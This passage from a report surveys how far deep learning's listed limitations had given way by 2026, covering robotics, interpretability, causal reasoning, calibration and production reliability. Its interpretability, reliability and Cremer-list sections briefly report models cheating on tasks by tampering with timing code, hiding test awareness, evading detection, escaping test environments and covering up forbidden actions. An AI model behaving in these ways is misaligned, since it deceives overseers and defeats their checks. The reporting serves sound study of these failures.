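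Web pretraining teaches a robot model what things are called, how they look and what people use them for. Brohan and colleagues could ask RT-2 to move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, although none of the robot recordings had mentioned her. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without that pretraining. The two models performed about equally on familiar tasks.

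Another comparison in the same study gives the clearest evidence that scale helped. A model with 5 billion parameters trained only on robot recordings scored 9% on the unfamiliar cases. The same network scored 44% when it started from web pretraining, and one with 55 billion parameters scored 63%. But Brohan and colleagues found that the robot learned no new movements from the web data. It could apply "pick up" to a new object, but it could not learn to wring out a cloth from text about cloths.

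### How new were the objects, rooms and tasks?

In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its next model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. A wheeled robot with two arms put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and tidied bedrooms. The objects and rooms were new, but the kinds of chores were the same as in training, and the robot still made mistakes that a person would not. Later that year the company added reinforcement learning, so that a robot that had learned by copying people could improve through its own practice. This roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours. Irpan's objections applied less here because the robot already succeeded often enough to learn from the reward.

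Google DeepMind's robots have improved quickly but unevenly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model of that name, released in July 2026, can do some tasks it wasn't trained on. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's success rates. A humanoid picked up objects from a table 68% of the time and from the floor 46%. With five-fingered hands, it sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44%. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that its robots also need to move faster.

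*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version in November. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives some of its gains over the earlier model used for comparison. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

The best-known result comes from two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the production line needed and put each in the right container. One model kept track of the job and another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials or the robot's speed. If each attempt is one bracket and the robot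 handles 100 an hour, someone has to correct about four mistakes an hour. A production line uses the same parts every day, so the result is better evidence of reliability at one job than of handling new objects.

General language models can now also control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting, layout and props. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

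GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt to play a melody on a toy piano, add on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart. But across 90 attempts by all the models, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Unlike a piano key, which stays in place and moves in one direction, a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

| System | Result | Objects | Surroundings | Task |
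|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand (2019) | 20% to 60% | Same cube | Same laboratory | Same as in training |
| RT-2 (2023) | 62% | New in some tests | New in some tests | Familiar movements |
| π0.5 (2025) | Tidied kitchens and bedrooms | New | New homes | Kinds of chore seen in training |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (2026) | 96% | Standard factory parts | Two working factories | One fixed job |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 61% | Varied | New simulated rooms | Practised five times |

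The percentages in the table do not form a trend because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. The biggest change has been in the variety of conditions robots can handle. In 2019, handling one object in one cage was a major result, and six years later a robot could do chores in an unfamiliar kitchen.

High scores on standard tests can hide how much robot models still depend on familiar conditions. 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, reports that leading models score above 97% on LIBERO, a popular simulated test with fixed scenes. Other prominent models scored only about 50% on two more varied tests. That comparison is loose because the models differed, but a 2025 study called LIBERO-Plus tested the same models before and after modest changes, such as moving the camera or the robot's starting position, and found that scores of around 95% could drop below 30%.

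### Is the problem data, touch or physics?

Robots have far less training data than language models do. π0 trained on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, a little over a year of continuous activity. By late 2025, the company Generalist AI had collected 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. Leading language models have trained on trillions of words, which people had already written and put online for other purposes. Driverless cars can also learn from ordinary traffic, but people don't normally record the forces in their fingers during everyday tasks such as washing dishes.

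Robot data is scarce largely because physical trials take so much time and labor, although the two are often given as separate explanations for slow progress. A language model can attempt a million mathematics problems in parallel while a program checks the answers. One robot arm making one attempt a minute would need almost two years to make a million attempts, and someone would have to reset the objects between attempts.

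Simulation would solve this if it were accurate enough. Suppose two fingers hold a glass of mass *m* by pressing on opposite sides with force *N*. Friction can support at most μ*N* at each finger, where μ depends on the two surfaces, so the glass stays up only if

$$N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where *g* is the strength of gravity. A 300-gram glass needs about 2.5 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.6, as it might be when the glass is dry, and about 4.9 newtons if it is wet and μ is 0.3. A robot that learned its grip on the dry glass will drop the wet one, and one that always squeezes hard may break something thinner. Contact also begins abruptly. If the simulated glass is two millimetres out of place, the robot may touch nothing at all. Cloth, liquids and tangled cables are harder still, because their shape has no short description.

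OpenAI trained its network on so many inaccurate simulations that it learned to adjust to whatever conditions it met. This worked for one cube after 13,000 simulated years, but learning to handle every object in a kitchen this way would take a lot of computation. The robot in Artificial Analysis's results exists only in simulation, so some of its successes might not carry over to a real kettle.

Rodney Brooks emphasises poor touch sensing as an explanation for the slower progress. In a September 2025 essay, he wrote that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robots learn dexterity from video, which contains no touch information. He cited an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match.

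The experiment also shows that the task was possible without feeling in the fingertips, and some robots now manage surprisingly well with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits he badly underestimated the robots. Two of the challenges, inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, seemed to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both without force sensors, after people had demonstrated each task by remote control.

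Those demonstrations also help separate hardware limits from software limits. If a person can do a job through the robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough for that job, and whatever is still missing is in the software. Remote operators can do many household tasks this way, although usually much more slowly than with their own hands.

Touch might matter for tasks such as screwing in a light bulb. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics 2, using five-fingered hands, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A bulb already in its socket will come out if the robot keeps turning it, but to screw one in, the robot has to find the thread, which people do mostly by feel. Better hands are not enough, though. Humanoid.guide reports stronger results with simple two-fingered grippers, 74% on general picking and placing, although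 the tasks were different. A hand with 22 movable joints can do more than a gripper, but the network controlling it can also make more kinds of mistakes.

The shortage of data has the most support of these explanations, because adding data has repeatedly improved results with the same hands and sensors. Poor touch sensing probably holds robots back on a smaller set of tasks and slows them down on many others.

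### Does more robot data help?

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power of the number of objects and places in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. It is therefore much better to record 1,600 demonstrations across 32 places, with 50 in each, than to record them all in one kitchen.

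To check these findings, four people spent an afternoon collecting data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The resulting networks succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects, but each could do only one task. The study does not show how many tasks a robot must be trained on before it can do one it was not trained on.

Physical Intelligence found a similar effect of variety with its π0.5 model. The robot did better in unfamiliar homes as the company added more homes to the training data, and after about 100 it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. Most of the model's training examples came from other sources, including other types of robot and pictures from the web. Open X-Embodiment, an earlier project, pooled recordings from 22 types of robot and also found that data from one type could improve another's performance.

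Generalist AI reported in 2025 that its models' prediction error fell as a power of the amount of robot data, much as a language model's loss does. Its smallest models, with about a billion parameters, stopped improving as data grew, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. This is the closest robotics has come to the scaling law for text, but the company measured how well the models predicted recorded movements. A small error in one movement can make a robot drop a glass, so the result doesn't establish how often the robots would succeed.

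Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* describes a similar approach, in which the developers trained on a huge number of tasks instead of perfecting one at a time. They expected the ability to generalise to emerge from this variety, and say that it did. They describe their method but do not compare models trained on different amounts of data.

### Human hands in 2036

Brooks wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. He doubts that language models address the main difficulty. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics.

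Brooks's older predictions have held up well. In 2018 he wrote that dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no robot before 2028 would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. When he reviewed the second prediction in mid-2026, he had not seen a robot do even one of those tasks reliably. He also had not seen a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He complained that companies film their humanoids on tidy sets with wide walkways. Physical Intelligence did test robots in real homes, but those robots had wheels and did not have to climb stairs.

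The strongest evidence for faster progress is recent. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index. On the five tests it has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Two general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now lead the index, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

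On the hardest tasks with real robots, though, the best language model fully succeeds only one time in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens, mostly because it requires about ten attempts, at roughly three minutes and $11.50 each. Raising the success rate to 90% would cut the cost of a completed task to around $12, even if attempts got no faster. Playground calculates that the model would reach that rate within a year at the pace of improvement since September, but only about 25% at the slower pace of the previous two years.

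Three months is a short period to project a year from, and Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in them. The ranking also depends on the test. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on another simulated contest, describes how four slightly older language models beat a dedicated robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to it at practical jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until it was prompted to use the handles.

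It is also unclear how much of the recent jump came from scale. In Playground's index, a language model's skill with robots usually matches its skill at coding, but GPT-6.2 Astra is much better with robots than its coding scores predict. The firm suspects that developers have begun training their models specifically for robot use. Performance also depends on the robot's control software. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that even then, the robot has to wait between commands while the model computes the next one.

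Brooks could be right about hands even if the industry's optimistic predictions come true. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, predicted in August 2026 that robots would be able to do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places within two to ten years. Such robots could take over a good deal of manual work with a pair of slow grippers and still be far clumsier than a person.

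The limitation on manipulation partly gave way, but later and less than those in language. Robots now do much of what the first Amazon contest required. In 2025 Amazon said that Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, could pick and stow about three-quarters of the types of item the company stocks, about as fast as its employees. In newer tests, however, many leading models fail about half the time when scenes vary. Reliable use of fingers is still rare. Ordinary use is also limited. Shipments of humanoids almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but 虎嗅网 reports that fewer than a fifth went into production work, while more than 60% went to research and education.

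The progress came from combining scale with other methods. Larger pretraining helped robots recognise unfamiliar objects and understand instructions, while demonstrations, reinforcement learning and better control software taught them to move. If Playground's faster projection is right, the best systems will complete most of today's hardest real-robot tasks by the end of 2027, which would be hard to explain if touch were the main obstacle.

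## How do the complete lists of limitations score today?

So far, this report has covered the limitations with the best tests. The complete lists also include complaints about opacity, causal reasoning and engineering, and entries as vague as "positing unobservables".

### Marcus's ten concerns

| Concern | Verdict | Main cause of improvement | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data hungry | Partly gave way | Larger pretraining | Models learn a word from its definition, but only after reading far more than a child hears |
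| 2. Transfers poorly | Partly gave way | Larger, more varied pretraining | Models recognise most of the photographs that networks failed on in 2019, but not altered animals |
| 3. No natural way to handle hierarchy | Partly gave way | Scale with other methods | Models pass SCAN, but length and novelty still lower accuracy |
| 4. Struggles with open-ended inference | Gave way | Scale with other methods | Scores match people's on trick questions |
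| 5. Opaque | Persisted | Mainly something else (new research tools) | Researchers can read some concepts but cannot fully explain a decision |
| 6. Lacks prior knowledge and common sense | Gave way | Scale with other methods | Scores match people's on old and new questions in words |
| 7. Confuses causation with correlation | Partly gave way | Scale with other methods | Models know familiar causes but are weaker on "what if" questions |
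| 8. Presumes a stable world | Partly gave way | Mainly something else (driving data, engineering, human help) | Driverless taxis crash less than people, but road closures forced them off freeways |
| 9. Cannot be fully trusted | Persisted | Mainly something else (adversarial training, filters) | Attacks still work, and models still invent answers |
| 10. Hard to engineer with | Persisted | Mainly something else (testing, monitoring) | Updates that pass their tests still misbehave in use |

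Of Marcus's ten concerns, two gave way, five partly gave way and three persisted. The sixth counts as having given way because all of his questions were in words; if he had asked about pictures, it would count as only partly giving way. The second and eighth both describe failure under distribution shift, so the tally counts this weakness twice.

### What researchers can read inside a network

When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number, called an activation, whose meaning is not labeled. Marcus thought this might not matter in the long run if systems were robust enough.

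Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations into English. One copy of a model writes an explanation of some activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the explanation has to carry information about the activations.

The method can reveal things that a model leaves out of its answers. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the explanations included the planned rhyme, "rabbit", before the model had written it. In a test of whether Claude would delete important files while coding, 16% of the explanations showed signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although its answers never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

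Anthropic also trained a small model to have a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor usually failed, but it did much better with these explanations, finding the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

The explanations can also be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the text. Researchers can check a quotation against the text, but they have no equivalent check for a claim about the model's reasoning. Each explanation takes hundreds of tokens, so reading every activation in a long session would be impractical.

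A fuller account would trace how parts of the network work together to produce an answer, as researchers did with induction heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most such detailed studies cover small models or narrow tasks, rather than planning or deception in the most capable systems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

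Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, challenged this pessimism in October 2026. Researchers had long thought networks were tangled because single units seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata re-examined a unit in an early image network that responded to both cars and cats, and argued that it detected a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Cammarata now considers most units readable and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so the percentage is best read as "almost none". Even if Cammarata is right about single units, researchers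 would still have to work out how billions of connections combine them.

Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers have better tools than in 2018, but they are losing one of the easiest ways to see what a model is doing as models become more capable.

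### Causes and correlations

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Suppose a school has 50 struggling pupils and 50 strong ones, and gives tutoring mostly to those who struggle:

| Pupils | Passed with tutoring | Passed without tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 20 of 40 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Strong | 9 of 10 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
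| All | 29 of 50 (58%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

1. **Association** asks what the records show. Tutored pupils passed less often, 58% compared with 70%.
2. **Intervention** asks what would happen if the school changed something. If it tutored everyone, the pass rate would be the average of 50% and 90%, or 70%, because the two groups are the same size. If it tutored nobody, the rate would be the average of 30% and 80%, or 55%. Tutoring therefore helps, provided that nothing else influenced both who got it and who passed.
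3. **Counterfactuals** ask what would have happened in a particular case. Leo struggled, had tutoring and passed. Would he have passed without it? Even a perfect experiment could only put the chance somewhere between 0% and 60%. It is exactly 60% if tutoring never causes anyone to fail.

A network trained only on the school's records learns the first level. Language models can also learn from what people write about experiments, mistakes and causes. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two things caused the other, such as altitude and temperature, in 97% of cases in a standard collection. But the collection was already online, and GPT-4 could reproduce parts of it. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed the familiar topics and asked models to infer causes from correlations between variables labeled only with letters, and the models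 did little better than guessing.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) tested the step from the second level to the third with short programs, so that a computer could calculate the correct answers. Accuracy fell by 25% to 40% on the counterfactual questions, even for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Training smaller models on such problems with reinforcement learning also improved their answers to counterfactual math questions, but training them to copy a stronger model's solutions did not.

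Today's best models are much stronger and could easily do the tutoring calculation. With real records, though, someone first has to recognise that ability influenced who got a tutor. The limitation in causal reasoning has partly given way, and the evidence for this is weakest at the third level.

### Knowing when an answer is a guess

An unreliable system is much more useful if its confidence shows which answers to check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers group answers by confidence and calculate the calibration error,

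$$\text{error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

where group *b* contains *n_b* of the *N* answers, *a_b* is the share that are right and *c_b* is their average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but right 70% of the time, its error is 20 points.

Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that one image network had a calibration error of about 17 points, and that dividing its raw scores by a single well-chosen constant reduced the error to about one point. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that this fix works less well on unfamiliar images. Language models are often well calibrated straight after pretraining. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice questions was under one point after pretraining, and about seven points after the later training that made it a useful assistant.

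Later training can also encourage models to invent answers. When OpenAI tested its models on facts about public figures in April 2025, o3 answered 33% of the questions falsely, twice the rate of the older o1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) blames tests that give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing improves the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

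OpenAI reported results for two small models on a set of obscure factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. Ranking them by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

Models' inability to recognise uncertainty appears to have only partly given way. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis asked models 6,000 difficult questions, and Gemini 3 Pro answered the most correctly, just over half. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time rather than declining to answer. By the autumn of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 400 court cases involving material invented by AI. Newer models may do better.

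### Reliability in production

Marcus's last concern came from an essay by Google engineers, who compared machine learning to a high-interest credit card. A team could quickly build something that worked, then face years of problems because nobody could guarantee what it would do in new circumstances. Building has become far easier in one respect, because a developer can now adapt one pretrained model to thousands of jobs by writing instructions. Each job used to need its own network and training data.

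Guarantees have not improved to match. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's automated tests and a trial with some users had gone well, and it had overruled a few expert testers who felt something was off. That summer, three bugs in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for weeks. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A language model with a bug can produce slightly worse answers that look normal, whereas ordinary software tends to fail the same way each time.

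Systems can also do much less when they must be more reliable. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, but tasks of only 27 minutes with an 80% success rate. Later models manage longer tasks, but few businesses would accept an 80% success rate from a worker.

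The failures have also become more serious as models do more on their own. Lindsey's examples of recent unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems include cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. *Media Monitor* says that groups of AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, often without the companies noticing. Developers now limit such damage with staged releases, monitoring and quick withdrawals. These measures are sensible, but nobody can guarantee how the models will behave, so the concern persisted.

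### Cremer's list

The table published by Cremer and Whittlestone has 34 entries, which sort as follows under the same rule:

| Verdict | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gave way | 8 | Common sense, grammar, reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, analogical reasoning, variable binding, generating valuation functions |
| Partly gave way | 20 | Causal reasoning, meta-learning, architecture search, hierarchical decomposition, cross-domain generalization, representation, disentanglement, object permanence, visual question answering, uncertainty estimation, positing unobservables, reinterpretation, theorising, flexible memory, efficient learning, active learning, learning from inaccessible data, brittle environments, learning in simulation, context-sensitive decisions |
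| Persisted | 5 | Interpretability, continual learning, learning from dynamic data, scalability, metric identification |
| Cannot be scored | 1 | Conscious perception |

"Generating valuation functions" means judging things by a newly given rule, which models can do when the rule is in the prompt. "Variable binding" means attaching a symbol to an idea and reusing it, as with the made-up word "schmister". The scores for concept formation and analogical reasoning both depend on how models do on Chollet's puzzles.

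Deep learning's lack of object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, has been partly overcome. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested a network that had learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. It distinguished possible from impossible events 98% of the time on a 2018 test that covered object permanence, but only 62% of the time on a newer test, where guessing would score 50%.

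"Reinterpretation" means revising a conclusion in light of new information. Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that models did 39% worse on average when the details of a task arrived over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to settle on an answer too early and stick to it. Theorising has a similarly mixed record. Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out research ideas, some from people and some from a 2024 model. The model's ideas were rated higher before anyone tried them, but their ratings fell further afterwards than those of the human ideas.

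Automated architecture search had produced a record-setting image network by 2019, but leading language models still use variants of the transformer, which people designed in 2017. The small office shop that Anthropic let Claude run in 2025 is an example of a brittle environment, where feedback is slow and unclear. Claude lost money and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, although a later version of the shop did better.

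Two of the entries that persisted, scalability and metric identification, have not come up before in this form. Scalability means learning new things without disproportionately more data or computation, and the scaling law describes the opposite. Metric identification means choosing a measure of success that a system cannot satisfy without doing the task. METR reported in 2025 that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research problems, for example by tampering with the code that timed it. In 2026 Anthropic caught Claude Mythos Preview cheating on a training task while its activations suggested that it was working out how to avoid detection.

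The counts depend heavily on how the experts divided up the limitations. Learning continually and learning from dynamic data, for example, are close to the same problem. The table also has no entry for adversarial attacks or robot hands, two areas with some of the slowest progress.

### How the counts move

A looser or stricter meaning of "overcome" changes the result more than any single verdict does:

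| What "overcome" means | Marcus's 10 | Cremer's 33 that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Models pass a test from the period | 6 | 15 |
| Models meet all three conditions | 2 | 8 |
| Nobody needs to check the work | 0 | 2 |

The first row adds Marcus's first, second, third and seventh concerns to the two that gave way. For Cremer's list, it adds causal reasoning, hierarchical decomposition, disentanglement, cross-domain generalization, object permanence, efficient learning and visual question answering, where a model passed the estimated human score in 2021. Many of the remaining entries never had an agreed test.

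The last row is the least certain because it depends on the job. Grammar qualifies, and so does mathematical reasoning when a proof-checking program can reject the mistakes. Common sense no longer qualifies because even the leading models occasionally get easy questions wrong, which is too often for work that involves hundreds of decisions a day.

### "Still true" or already overcome?

Earlier assessments of the lists differed even more than these rows do. In 2023, a reader who came across Cremer's list on the forum LessWrong wrote that models had already broken through most of the barriers, and gave grammar as an example. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) reviewed about twenty claims from the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He marked nearly all of them "still true" or undecided, and none false.

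The reader and Marcus were both judging systems about as capable as GPT-4. The reader was asking whether a model could do something at all, which a single success can establish. Many of Marcus's claims were that models still made some kind of mistake, and a single failure is enough to show that. If a model succeeds 80% of the time, ten independent attempts will almost certainly include a success and have an 89% chance of including a failure, so the same ten attempts could support both conclusions.

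Part of the gap comes from how Marcus worded his claims. He wrote that machines were a long way from "genuinely" understanding language, and no test score can refute that unless someone defines genuine understanding. Several of his other claims, such as that AI attracts a lot of hype, were not about limitations. He did concede that he would soften the title to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all.

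One of Marcus's verdicts is now plainly false. He wrote that self-driving cars had "still no commercial rollout", which was already doubtful in March 2024, when Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. He also wrote that scaling had not solved any of the problems he had raised. Models have since reached human scores on trick questions that GPT-4o mostly got wrong, though mainly through reinforcement learning. He suggested that a plateau might be coming, but pretraining losses at OpenAI began to fall faster in 2026.

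His verdict that reliable automated medical advice did not exist needs qualifying. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had an OpenAI model checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. This shows that the model was useful as a second opinion, but the study did not test it treating patients alone.

Other verdicts have held up. American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists in 2025, nine years after Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would replace them. No robot comes close to Rosey, the cartoon housekeeper who could safely carry out almost any household request. Models still make stupid errors and invent facts, though much less often than in 2024. A score of "still true" doesn't show that improvement.

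## What separates the limitations that gave way from those that persisted?

Whether a limitation gave way depended little on whether it concerned language or vision. Language models now do as well as people on Winograd schema questions, such as whether "it" refers to a trophy or a suitcase, but an instruction hidden in an email can still mislead them. Image networks now recognise most of the photographs they got wrong in 2019, but changes too small for people to see still cause them to misclassify a photograph.

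Researchers and commentators have proposed four better explanations: how much data was available, whether average or worst-case performance matters, whether a program can check the answers, and how long ago a skill evolved. Each accounts for some of the outcomes but is wrong about others.

### The supply of data

Far more text than robot recordings was available for training. Generalist AI had collected 270,000 hours of robot recordings by late 2025. Someone talking for that long at 150 words a minute would say about 2.4 billion words, while leading language models have trained on trillions. The comparison is crude because an hour of video contains far more detail than an hour of speech, but it gives an idea of the shortage. Robots have also improved as developers collected more varied recordings, which is what we would expect if a lack of data had held them back.

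Go programs are the clearest counterexample. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so only computing power limits the number of training games, yet newly trained opponents still beat the versions that researchers had tried to protect. One likely reason is that self-play mostly produces positions that strong players reach. These opponents won with a strategy that is bad against almost anyone else, so the training games contained little that resembled it.

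The coverage of training data therefore matters more than its quantity. Robots, for example, learn more from demonstrations recorded in many places than from the same number recorded in one. But coverage does not explain every limitation that gave way, because models now solve most of François Chollet's grid puzzles, which he designed so that stored examples would be of little use.

### Average and worst cases

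Training lowers a model's average error, and most users experience something close to the average. If a model gets one input in 10,000 badly wrong, most users would never notice, but an attacker who tries 50,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding at least one such failure. If more training makes these failures ten times rarer, ordinary users encounter a tenth as many, but the attacker can restore the 99% chance by trying 500,000 inputs, which is easy for a program. Real attackers need far fewer attempts because they can often work out which changes to an input will do the most damage.

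This explains why adversarial examples persisted while ordinary accuracy rose sharply, and why unlimited practice did not protect the Go programs. It does not explain failures that happen without an attacker. Gemini Robotics 2 failed to seal a ziplock bag in 60% of its attempts, and language models lose count of identical items.

Driverless cars are an intermediate case. No attacker chooses the road conditions, but a fleet that drives millions of miles will meet rare events. Prospect's examples are a box falling off a lorry and a drive through snow, which a car's software has to learn about in addition to thousands of hours of normal traffic. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* suggests that machine learning's early commercial uses left engineers unprepared for this. Engineers who worked on adverts could call a problem solved once average accuracy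 was high, because a badly chosen advert does almost no harm, whereas a single mistake in a car or a hospital can kill someone.

### The arithmetic of reliability

A model can also fail often without an attacker or a rare event if its task has many steps. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent and it cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps is

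$$P = p^{\,n}$$

Suppose an assistant books a work trip in 20 steps, such as checking the calendar, comparing trains and entering a passport number. A model that scores 96% when a benchmark tests each step separately completes the whole booking only 44% of the time, while a model that scores 99% completes it 82% of the time. The benchmark scores alone would make both models appear to have solved the problem.

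| Accuracy per step | Completes 20 steps | Completes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 44% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

To complete 99% of its bookings, a model needs to get 99.95% of the steps right. The weaker model would have to reduce its errors from one step in 25 to one in 2,000. That eightyfold reduction would raise the benchmark score by less than four points, so a chart of scores would look almost flat while the assistant became useful.

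The formula is too pessimistic if mistakes cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its bookings and gets only 92% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 96% per step, but it completes 59% of all bookings instead of 44%. Correcting mistakes helps even more. A model that corrects three-quarters of its errors has an effective accuracy of 99% per step, which raises its completion rate from 44% to 82%.

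The formula overestimates performance if a model is less accurate in use than in testing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate when its developer validated it. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. Changing the number of steps would not have helped, because the tool's single prediction was already wrong too often.

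Whether a skill looks solved also depends on the standard the work must meet. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports a study that scored the output of late-2025 models from 1 to 9. The models reached 7, meaning the work was usable without edits, on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50%. An employer who needs passable summaries and one who needs excellent ones could therefore disagree about whether the same model can do the job.

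### Answers that a program can check

Since 2024, models have improved fastest on problems where a program can check the result. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker will identify it. Without the checker, a mathematician would have to read 500 plausible proofs to find the five or so that were right. One correct attempt is therefore enough when there is a checker, whereas a model under attack has to withstand every attempt. Developers can also use the checker's results as rewards in reinforcement learning.

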